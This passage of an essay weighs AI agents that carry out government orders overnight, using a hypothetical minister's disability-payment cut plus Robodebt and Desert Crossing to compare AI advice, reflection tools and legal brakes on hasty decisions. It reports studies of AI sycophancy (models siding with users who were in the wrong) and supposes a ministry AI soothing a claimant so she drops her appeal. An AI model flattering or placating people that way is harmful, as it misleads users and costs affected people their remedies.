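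In the larger of two experiments, with 1,681 people, some participants first sent their partner an emoji, while others chose one privately. Sending an emoji slightly reduced people's tendency to punish partners who had exploited them, but choosing one privately did not, and it also made people cooperate less and punish more indiscriminately. The result for private emojis conflicts with an earlier experiment by Dickinson and Masclet, described by Philippsen and colleagues, which found that private messages reduced punishment. That experiment also found that a cooling-off wait reduced punishment more if people rated their emotions during it.

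An AI system might do more good by helping the minister write an angry public statement than by letting the minister vent about the gang in private. If the order is partly meant to show that the minister will not put up with fraud, a statement could do that the same evening without stopping payments and harming 90,000 people. The effect on players in the larger experiment was small, though, and a minister who has promised tough action in public may feel obliged to take it.

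### Using AI to reinterpret the cause

Reappraisal means reducing an emotion by reinterpreting the event that caused it. An employee angry at a rude colleague, for example, might consider that the colleague has problems at home. AI systems are good at suggesting such interpretations. Li, Herderich and Goldenberg (2024), in *Skill but not Effort Drive GPT Overperformance over Humans in Cognitive Reframing*, compared GPT-4 with people in four studies with 3,740 participants in total. Raters judged GPT-4's reappraisals of made-up situations to be better than those of trained humans. Paying people to do better made them spend longer on the task but did not narrow the gap. Participants rated a reappraisal lower when told that AI had produced it, but they still rated GPT-4's above the humans'. GPT-4 also did better than humans in live conversations about participants' own problems.

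These ratings don't show how much less angry people become, but Li and Shih measured anger itself in *Managing Anger*. They asked 1,208 American employees to describe something at work that had made them angry, then discuss it with an expert in managing emotions. The expert was always GPT-4o, but about half of the participants believed they were talking to a woman called Emily Carter. In some conversations, GPT-4o offered only reappraisal. In others, it also offered emotional validation, which meant naming the person's feelings, accepting them as reasonable and claiming to share them.

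On average, anger fell from 5.31 to 4.10 on a scale from 1 to 7. The groups differed:

| Supposed partner and method | Average fall in anger | Rated success in managing anger (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| AI, reappraisal only | 0.92 | 3.4 |
| AI, reappraisal and validation | 1.18 | 3.8 |
| Human, reappraisal only | 1.24 | 4.0 |
| Human, reappraisal and validation | 1.49 | 4.3 |

Knowing the partner was an AI reduced the benefit, but validation made up for most of that loss. The size of the loss may be slightly uncertain because Li and Shih excluded 87 people who did not believe their partner was human.

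No group merely waited, so some of the fall may have come from the passing of time. The program delayed each reply by 30 to 50 seconds to imitate a person typing, and there were at least five rounds of messages. Participants also had to write at least 80 words about the incident before they started. The differences between the groups are better evidence than the overall fall, because everyone went through the same procedure. Among people who knew they were talking to AI, validation accounted for about a quarter of a point.

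The average participant was still moderately angry afterwards, and Li and Shih did not test whether anyone made a different decision. The participants were recalling past incidents, while the minister's humiliation is in that day's newspaper. Validation might backfire if the minister took "I can see why you're furious" as approval of the rule.

The subject of the reappraisal probably matters more than how well it calms the minister. An AI system might suggest that the gang's members were desperate for money, which could calm the minister without improving the decision. Or it might suggest that many of the people on the list have simply moved house. That could also calm the minister, but it bears on the rule, and officials can check whether it is true.

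### A coach and a warning system

Forethought's *Design Sketches* describes two tools that are closer to what the minister needs. The first, "reflection scaffolding", is an AI coach that helps people examine their own thinking. It would work roughly like this:

1. During the first sessions, it builds up a picture of the user's psychology, which it stores in encrypted form on the user's own device.
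2. The user and the coach agree on what kind of help the user wants.
3. The user talks or writes about the problem, and can also let the coach watch for signs of emotion on video.
4. The coach mostly stays quiet. Now and then it asks a question, repeats something it has heard or challenges a claim that seems wrong.
5. It helps the user separate "what I want" from what they think they should want, and arranges later check-ins.

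The AI could ask the minister, for example, whether the aim is to stop the gang or to avoid looking foolish. A minister who mainly wanted to stop the gang might notice that the rule does little to find its members.

The coach is no use to someone who never opens it. Forethought's second tool, the "guardian angel", runs all the time and looks for moments when the user is about to do something they may regret:

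1. It reads recent messages, changes to documents, the calendar and the user's earlier commitments.
2. It looks for common kinds of trouble, such as legal or ethical risks, and for signs that the user is tired, rushed or upset.
3. Depending on how serious the problem seems, it does nothing, shows a small visual cue, asks a gentle question or gives a full warning. The user can also allow it to alert someone they trust.
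4. It suggests alternatives, such as rewriting a message, putting off the decision or asking someone else to look at it.

In the minister's case, the system might detect the late hour, the angry messages to officials and the number of people affected. It might also find that the minister promised last year to consult disability groups before changing the rules.

Forethought proposes a "heated-email guard" as one of its starter projects. It would flag an angry email before the user sends it, and might suggest reviewing the email after a cooldown period. In that case, AI would be recommending a wait instead of replacing it. But it could recommend waiting only for the emails that need it, whereas slow execution delays every order.

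A good detector would therefore save a lot of time, but it would make mistakes. It might interrupt harmless messages so often that people switched it off, or fail to flag a furious minister who writes politely. Forethought acknowledges that people would tolerate the tool only if it were very reliable. It also warns that those who would gain most from help with reflection, including important decision-makers in government, may be among the least likely to use it.

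### Whether chatbots deepen reflection

People often think less thoroughly before a decision than they believe. *Reflection Before Action* (Tarvirdians, Chandrasegaran and colleagues, 2025) introduced PROBE, a method for measuring how thoroughly people think. It sorts a person's thoughts about a decision into seven categories: feelings, beliefs, difficulties, intentions, experiences, insights and other people's perspectives. It then measures breadth, the range of categories the person covers, and depth, the share of thoughts they back up with reasons or details.

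Forty people used a chatbot to write about a major life decision, such as whether to have children or move to another country. On average, they covered 3.2 of the seven categories, and nobody covered all seven. About 80 percent elaborated on fewer than half of their thoughts. Yet they rated themselves about 3.9 out of 5 for breadth and 4 for depth. Other people's perspectives and insights from experience came up least often. The minister's decision mostly affects other people, so leaving out their perspectives would be a serious omission.

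In PROBE, Tarvirdians and colleagues deliberately kept their chatbot passive, so that it only introduced the topic and encouraged people to give details. They worry that ordinary chatbots steer people towards solutions, but they did not test this, so PROBE does not settle whether chatbots deepen reflection or cut it short. Eighty percent of the participants said they would like an AI system to help them reflect, often by pointing out things they had missed. *Reflecti-Mate* (2026) describes an agent that tries to do this by asking about the kinds of thought a person has neglected and asking follow-up questions about the others.

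A more active chatbot can unexpectedly leave people less sure of their plans. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2026) examines conversations from a trial in which young adults spent four days thinking about their careers. Some talked to an agent based on GPT-4o, and others answered nearly the same questions in an online form. In the larger of the trial's two studies, those who used the agent ended up slightly less committed to their plans and slightly more doubtful about them.

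The agent had instructions to ask "gently challenging" questions, but it challenged participants in only 1.2 percent of its turns, and more than half of them never received a challenge. By contrast, when someone would not pick one option, it almost always asked again. The commitments it then obtained were the weakest in all the conversations.

Participants who received more of these demands finished with more doubt, even after Nepal and colleagues adjusted for participants' initial doubt. The demands may have caused the doubt, or hesitant people may have prompted more of them. Newer models might also be better at challenging people.

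More doubt was disappointing for a programme meant to help people commit to a career, but it might be good for a furious minister. Repeated demands for a decision would be a problem in either case. An AI coach that keeps asking the minister whether to approve or cancel the rule could produce a decision the minister doesn't really believe in. The coach should accept "I don't know yet" as an answer, even if that means the decision has to wait until morning.

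### The missing comparison

No published study seems to compare AI help with a wait on the same consequential decision. Researchers have found that waiting can change what people choose, and that people report less anger after talking to AI. Nobody seems to have shown that a calming conversation with AI changes an angry person's decision as much as a wait does.

A suitable experiment would need at least four groups: people who decide at once, people who wait a day, people who talk to an AI system and then decide, and people who both talk to the AI and wait a day. A fifth group could spend as long on an unrelated questionnaire as others spend talking to the AI, to test whether the conversation has any effect beyond the time it takes. The choice should also affect somebody other than the decision-maker, since most of the harm from the disability rule falls on claimants.

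Such an experiment would have to be large. In the lottery version of the ultimatum game, 27.7 percent of people rejected an unfair offer when they answered immediately, and 20.5 percent did when they answered after a day. Researchers would need about 550 people facing an unfair offer in each group to detect a difference of that size reliably. They would need even more people to show that AI works as well as a wait, because they would have to rule out a difference smaller than the effect of the wait itself.

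Fear also needs separate study. An unfair offer is over once someone has made it, but a threat that frightens a leader may still be there the next morning. Waiting a day might then make the leader more afraid, or give the leader time to learn that the danger has passed.

### Whether the calmer choice is the better one

Responders in the ultimatum game accept lower offers when they have had time to calm down. In Grimm and Mengel's experiment, about two-thirds of responders who had to wait accepted 1 euro out of 10, so a proposer who offered 1 euro would earn about 5.94 euros on average, compared with at most 5 from an equal split. Without the wait, nobody accepted 1 euro, so the proposer did best by offering 5. If proposers know that responders will have time to calm down, a selfish proposer has less reason to be fair.

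People in power can exploit the effect of a delay. Grimm and Mengel note that public administrations often announce bad news on Friday afternoons, when people can't respond until Monday. Their experiment suggests that this may work. They also ask whether a person's immediate decision or the one made after a wait shows what they really want. The results don't answer that question, because someone who accepts 1 euro after ten minutes may have decided that rejecting it would be a pointless punishment, or may have lost the energy to object.

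Some of the studies that Li and Shih review found that angry people are more willing to confront unfair situations and put them right. Others found that angry people are less likely to take another person's point of view and more likely to see hostility where the evidence is ambiguous. The minister's anger may be a good reason to pursue the gang, but it may also distort the minister's judgment of who belongs to it when the evidence is ambiguous, such as an address that differs between two databases.

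Calming the minister could also be a mistake. An angry minister might order the ministry to restore payments it had wrongly stopped, then cool off for a week and accept officials' advice to wait for the next budget. An AI system that looked only for signs of anger would interrupt that order as readily as it would interrupt the disability rule. It also needs to consider who would be harmed and whether anyone could undo the damage.

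AI could also calm the people affected. Ruth may be furious that the ministry stopped her payments because she moved house. When the ministry's AI interviewer rings her, it could validate her anger and persuade her to reappraise the decision, on the grounds that the ministry is under pressure and probably means well. She might feel better and decide not to appeal, even though her payments would still be stopped.

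## Whether the principal heeds the warning

Suppose the AI brief on the disability rule is excellent. The minister learns from it that about 54,000 of the 90,000 flagged people probably have genuine claims, and that many of the letters will go to old addresses. The minister can still sign the order that evening, and AI agents will have stopped every payment by morning.

A brief is advice, so it works only by changing what the minister wants to do. Slow execution made it possible to limit what the minister could do, at least for a while, because a court or Parliament could step in while most of the payments were still running, whether or not the minister wanted to hear from them.

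Advice stops a bad order only if the minister asks for it, believes it and acts on it. In the earlier example, AI analysis cut the chance of a mistaken order from 30 to 5 percent, which assumes that the minister always follows it. Suppose instead, again with made-up numbers, that the minister asks for the analysis 80 percent of the time, believes 70 percent of the warnings in it, and acts on 80 percent of those:

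0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 ≈ 0.45

The analysis then prevents only 45 percent of the mistakes it could have prevented, so the chance of a mistaken order falls from 30 to about 19 percent. Slow execution would still spare about 13,000 people on average, instead of 3,500.

### A warning about Iraq

In June 1999, almost four years before the United States invaded Iraq, more than 70 people met to discuss what might follow the fall of Saddam Hussein. According to the Hoover Institution, they came from the State Department, the Defense Department, the National Security Council and the CIA, among others. US Central Command, the military headquarters responsible for the Middle East, sponsored the exercise, which was called Desert Crossing.

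*Post-Saddam Iraq* (Strother, 2006) describes the declassified documents, in which the participants warned of "rival forces bidding for power", a society splitting along religious or ethnic lines, and widespread bloodshed as factions tried to eliminate their enemies. They also doubted that secure borders and public order would be enough if the new government seemed weak or subservient to foreign powers.

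General Anthony Zinni, who led Central Command at the time, then asked the State Department and other agencies to take on parts of a reconstruction plan. By his account, they were not interested. He retired in 2000. When an invasion began to look likely, he called his old headquarters and told the staff to revisit Desert Crossing, but they said they had never heard of it.

Another general, Victor Renuart, said instead that planners had considered the conclusions but rejected them because they called for a much larger invasion force than Central Command favoured. Zinni's plan had assumed 400,000 troops, and Strother reports that Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld approved 240,000 fewer.

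Whether AI could have helped depends on which account is right. If the staff had forgotten the exercise, a briefing system with access to the archive would probably have found it in minutes. But if the planners knew about the warning and preferred a smaller force, a better search would have made no difference.

The almost four years between the exercise and the invasion don't seem to have helped either. Leaders had time to think again, but that was also long enough for Central Command to forget the exercise.

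Desert Crossing may seem more accurate in hindsight than it was, because Strother highlights the conclusions that resemble later events. A count of every prediction might be less impressive. It is also unclear what heeding the warning would have meant. Thomas Blanton, who directed the archive that published the documents, said in CBS News' *War Games In '99 Predicted Iraq Problems* that the exercise pointed to a failed state even with 400,000 troops. In that case, sending more troops would not have been enough to prevent that outcome.

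### Legal advice that never reached Cabinet

Australia's Robodebt scheme was much closer to the minister's rule. It compared the income people on benefits had declared with the income their employers had reported to the tax office. If someone didn't explain a difference, the computer spread the employer's figure evenly over the period of employment, often a whole year, and used the result to demand repayment.

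Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other half. The student's earnings total A$13,000, an average of A$500 over the year's 26 fortnights. Averaging would therefore make the student appear to have hidden A$500 in each fortnight on benefits, although the student earned nothing in that half of the year.

Under Australian law, benefits depended on what people actually earned each fortnight. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) quotes warnings that officials gave before the scheme began. In November 2014, an official at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, wrote that averaging "does not accord with legislation" and could produce incorrect debts. The department's lawyers advised in December that such debts "may not be derived consistently with the legislative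 framework". SBS reported that one official later said this advice should have ended the proposal immediately.

In February 2015, the Department of Human Services, which ran the payments, told ministers that the scheme would need a change in the law. By early March, the proposal for Cabinet said no new law was necessary and didn't mention averaging. Cabinet's spending committee approved it on 25 March, less than three months after the minister, Scott Morrison, had first asked for ideas.

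The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It found that one had intentionally misled the Department of Social Services while the two departments prepared the proposal, and that in 2017 the other had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government. It cleared the other four people it investigated, including Morrison. His proposal was one of 51 in a budget submission, and he had relied on his department's assurance that it was lawful. Committee members usually worked from summaries, with "scant regard to the attachments".

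An AI system could have read all 51 proposals and every attachment. If it also had the February briefing, it would probably have noticed that the legal warning had disappeared. This is a good argument for AI advice, but an official who wanted to hide the warning could have given the system only the final version.

### Three years of complaints

Robodebt is also evidence against relying on elapsed time. According to the *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), staff had previously reviewed about 20,000 suspicious files a year, contacting the person and often the employer. From September 2016, the automated system sent about 20,000 notices a week.

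Within months, newspapers carried many stories about people who had received demands for money they didn't owe. The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents community organisations, wrote to the minister in December 2016 to explain why averaging gave wrong results. The Department of Human Services paused the online system in January 2017 to make improvements, but ministers defended the scheme and attacked its critics in the media.

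The Ombudsman then investigated. Social Services officials first gave him new legal advice that supported averaging, without the 2014 advice that contradicted it. When he pressed them, they handed over the older advice with a false explanation. In April 2017, he reported that the scheme met the legal requirements, and ministers cited his report as proof for the next two years.

Some people appealed to a tribunal, which cancelled some debts because averaging alone could not prove them. The department followed the tribunal's directions in each case but kept using averaging for everyone else. In August 2018, a firm of solicitors sent the government draft advice that the method was not permissible, but the government did not have the advice finalised or act on it.

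The government did not stop basing debts solely on averaging until November 2019, five years after the first warning and almost three years after the first wave of complaints. By then, two people had taken their cases to the Federal Court, and the Solicitor-General had advised that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The government later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled debts of A$1.75 billion.

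In this case, evidence and objections emerged over time, but neither stopped the scheme until the government faced a court. Still, the Royal Commission concluded that abandoning or drastically revising the scheme at the beginning of 2017 would have prevented an enormous amount of hardship. If AI agents had carried out all 866,857 planned reviews in one night, even a government willing to listen would have learned about the problem too late to prevent any of the demands.

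### How AI advice changes minds

The executives who became more optimistic about Nvidia's share price after consulting ChatGPT did ask for advice, but it made their forecasts worse. One possible reason is that language models' own forecasts are biased. *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2025) found that they relied too much on recent trends, were too optimistic and gave too narrow a range of likely outcomes. Nvidia's price had risen steeply, so a forecast that extended the rise would have encouraged the executives' optimism. *ChatGPT's Stock Return Biases* (Markus' Academy, 2026), a summary of a talk by Green, reports that better instructions reduced the reliance on past returns only modestly.

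AI advisers also tend to flatter people. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 AI models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than humans did. In the study's 2025 preprint, the models also judged 2,000 personal disputes from an online forum whose readers had decided each time that the person asking was in the wrong. On average, the models took that person's side in 51 percent of cases.

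In one of the experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with an AI system. Those who talked to a flattering version rated themselves about one point more in the right, on a seven-point scale, than those who talked to a less flattering one. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they trusted the flattering version more and rated its answers more highly. The flattering version was less likely to mention the other person in the dispute, and in the minister's case the other people are the 90,000 claimants.

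Newer evidence is more encouraging. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had about 1,500 people make decisions such as how to invest money, how much to give a stranger, and whether to support a policy that raises both incomes and prices. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then decided immediately, while others talked to an AI system for a few minutes.

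The AI system gave 63 percent more arguments for a participant's initial view than against it. Yet the gap between the decisions of people with opposite leanings shrank by 0.22 standard deviations compared with people who had no conversation. The gap should have grown if people simply believed what they heard, and 82 percent of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had predicted that it would. When the system had instructions to be even more supportive, the gap shrank less but still did not grow.

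The two studies are compatible because they made different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues compared flattering AI with less flattering AI, while Conlon and Schwardmann also included people who had no AI advice. A flattering adviser may be worse than a frank one but still better than none, if it mentions a few facts its user had missed.

Conlon and Schwardmann's results also support the case for substitution. People's decisions moved closer together after conversations with more facts and more opposing arguments, but not after longer conversations. This suggests that the information mattered more than extra time to reflect, although participants were not randomly assigned to longer or more factual conversations.

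AI can change even stubborn beliefs quickly. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had 2,190 people who believed in a conspiracy theory discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo, which answered their particular reasons with evidence. Their belief fell by about 20 percent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. That is a large change for a short conversation, but someone who began 80 percent sure would end up 64 percent sure and still think the theory was probably true.

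The minister may be harder to persuade than the participants in these studies, who could change their minds without embarrassment, because the minister has promised the newspapers a crackdown. AI advice also made Conlon and Schwardmann's participants more confident in their decisions, so a minister who still favours the rule after the conversation might defend it more firmly. Costello and colleagues set up their AI system to argue with people, but the minister's office would choose its own system and could replace one that argued too much.

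### Adding a brake

Governments could combine AI analysis with a brake in several ways. Each design needs testing against a real emergency, because a brake can also stop a good order. Suppose hackers have redirected 5,000 claimants' payments to their own accounts. At 9 p.m., the minister orders a stop to the transfers, which are due to go out at midnight.

| Design, from weakest to strongest | Who can switch it off or get around it | Cost in the emergency |
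|---|---|---|
| Optional report | The minister, by not asking for it | None |
| Compulsory report | Cabinet, by waiving the rule, or officials, by leaving things out | Minutes, or hours if a lawyer has to sign it |
| AI that asks for confirmation | The minister, by saying yes | Seconds |
| Hold after a bad forecast | Whoever sets the threshold or words the question | None, or all the money if the forecast is a false alarm |
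| A second person's consent | Whoever appoints that person | The time it takes to reach them |
| Minimum wait that grows with the stakes | Parliament, if the wait is in law | All the money, unless the rule allows temporary steps |

The guardian angels and briefing tools that Forethought describes give optional reports. Forethought wants them to inform people and help them make real choices, and calls tools that constrain or manipulate those choices "fallen angels". That is sensible when people are deciding about their own lives, but the minister's decision affects other people. Forethought notes that "people can make endorsed decisions that are bad for the world", and a minister who wants to look tough might still endorse the disability rule after a week of careful reflection.

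**Compulsory reports.** The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that officials state in every new policy proposal whether it needs a change in the law. They would also have to attach any legal advice on that question and state whether the government's own solicitor had reviewed and agreed with it. The National Anti-Corruption Commission reports that the government has adopted these rules, and believes that independent legal advice would very probably have stopped Cabinet from approving Robodebt without a change in the law.

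The Robodebt proposal already came with a checklist that covered legislation, and officials filled it in wrongly. Attaching the original advice makes that harder, though busy ministers may still not read it. AI could help by moving a serious objection from the attachment into the summary. For the disability rule, the report could go to Parliament and the rest of the cabinet as well as the minister. But if the AI agents start work when it is sent, they will stop all the payments before most of these people open it.

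**Confirmation by the principal.** An AI agent can prepare the whole operation and then pause for confirmation before the first irreversible step. Some coding agents already ask for permission before deleting files. Asking takes little effort and can catch misunderstandings. The minister may have thought the rule would affect 900 people, and would be glad to learn the real number and be warned of possible evictions.

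However, the question goes to the same furious minister who gave the order, so it offers little protection if the minister understands the plan and wants it anyway. Asking too often would weaken that protection further, because nobody would read 90,000 separate requests. The agent should therefore ask once, just before it stops the payments.

A hold after a bad forecast delays only the orders that look dangerous. In the earlier option-value example, a sound rule gained 100 points, an unsound one lost 200, and the rule had a 60 percent chance of being sound. Suppose an unfavourable forecast triggers a wait, which loses 10 points but reveals whether the rule is sound, and the minister drops the rule if it is unsound.

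With a forecast that is right 90 percent of the time, the orders that go ahead immediately are worth 46 points, as before. The forecast is unfavourable in 42 percent of cases, and in a few of these the wait rescues a sound rule:

0.6 × 0.1 × 100 − 0.42 × 10 = 1.8

The total is 47.8 points, almost as much as the 50 from waiting every time, and more than half of the orders go ahead without delay. But if an unsound rule would lose 2,000 points, the same hold is worth −24.2 points, because the forecast misses a few unsound rules.

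Ministry officials could also cheat by rewording the question and rerunning the forecast until they like the answer. An unsound rule with a 10 percent chance of passing on one attempt would have a 41 percent chance of passing at least once in five independent attempts. Someone outside the ministry should word the question and keep a record of every run.

The minister can't get around a requirement for a second person's consent alone, but a second signature adds little if both people rely on the same misleading summary. An entire Cabinet committee approved Robodebt, and the Ombudsman's favourable report drew heavily on comments from the department he was investigating.

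The second person should have a separate source of information and nothing to gain from the order. For the disability rule, this could be an independent official with an AI system that can read the original files and is outside the ministry's control. A rota would ensure that someone could answer at night. With three hours' notice, the official could probably still approve the order against the hackers before midnight.

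The law could set a minimum wait that grows with the number of people affected and with how hard the harm would be to undo. A simple rule might require a day for an order affecting up to 1,000 people, a week for up to 10,000, and three weeks for anything larger. To avoid a long wait, the minister could split the disability rule into 90 orders of 1,000 people each and finish by the following night, so the law would have to count related orders together. It should also exempt orders that mainly restore what people have lost, such as payments the ministry wrongly stopped.

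Waiting helps only if someone has to look at what it reveals. Eighteen months passed between Cabinet's approval of Robodebt and the full launch. Pilots in 2015 had already shown that only about 40 percent of people made contact after receiving a notice, so it was predictable that the system would use income averaging against most recipients. The Royal Commission found that the department went ahead without a proper evaluation. The rule should therefore name the findings that would cancel or change the order before the wait begins.

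### A combined rule for the minister's order

A strong version for the disability rule would combine several of these designs. The minister could stop payments that night to the invented claimants the newspaper had exposed. The stop would end automatically after three days unless an independent official renewed it, which would protect anyone the newspaper had named by mistake. The same power would let the minister block the hackers' transfers before midnight.

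Everyone else on the list would keep their money for three weeks. On the first evening, AI agents would check the flagged claims against change-of-address records, and they could start phoning claimants the next day. The independent official would receive the results at the same time as the minister. After the three weeks, the order would need that official's consent, and it would lapse if more than an agreed share of the claims had proved genuine.

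Three weeks is about a thirteenth of the nine months the work used to take, so the ministry would keep most of the speed AI offers. But real fraudsters would collect benefits for those extra weeks, and some might use the time to correct their details. The official could also refuse good orders for fear of blame.

The government would have to pass such a rule on an ordinary day, because the minister would have strong reasons to reject it on the evening of the newspaper story.
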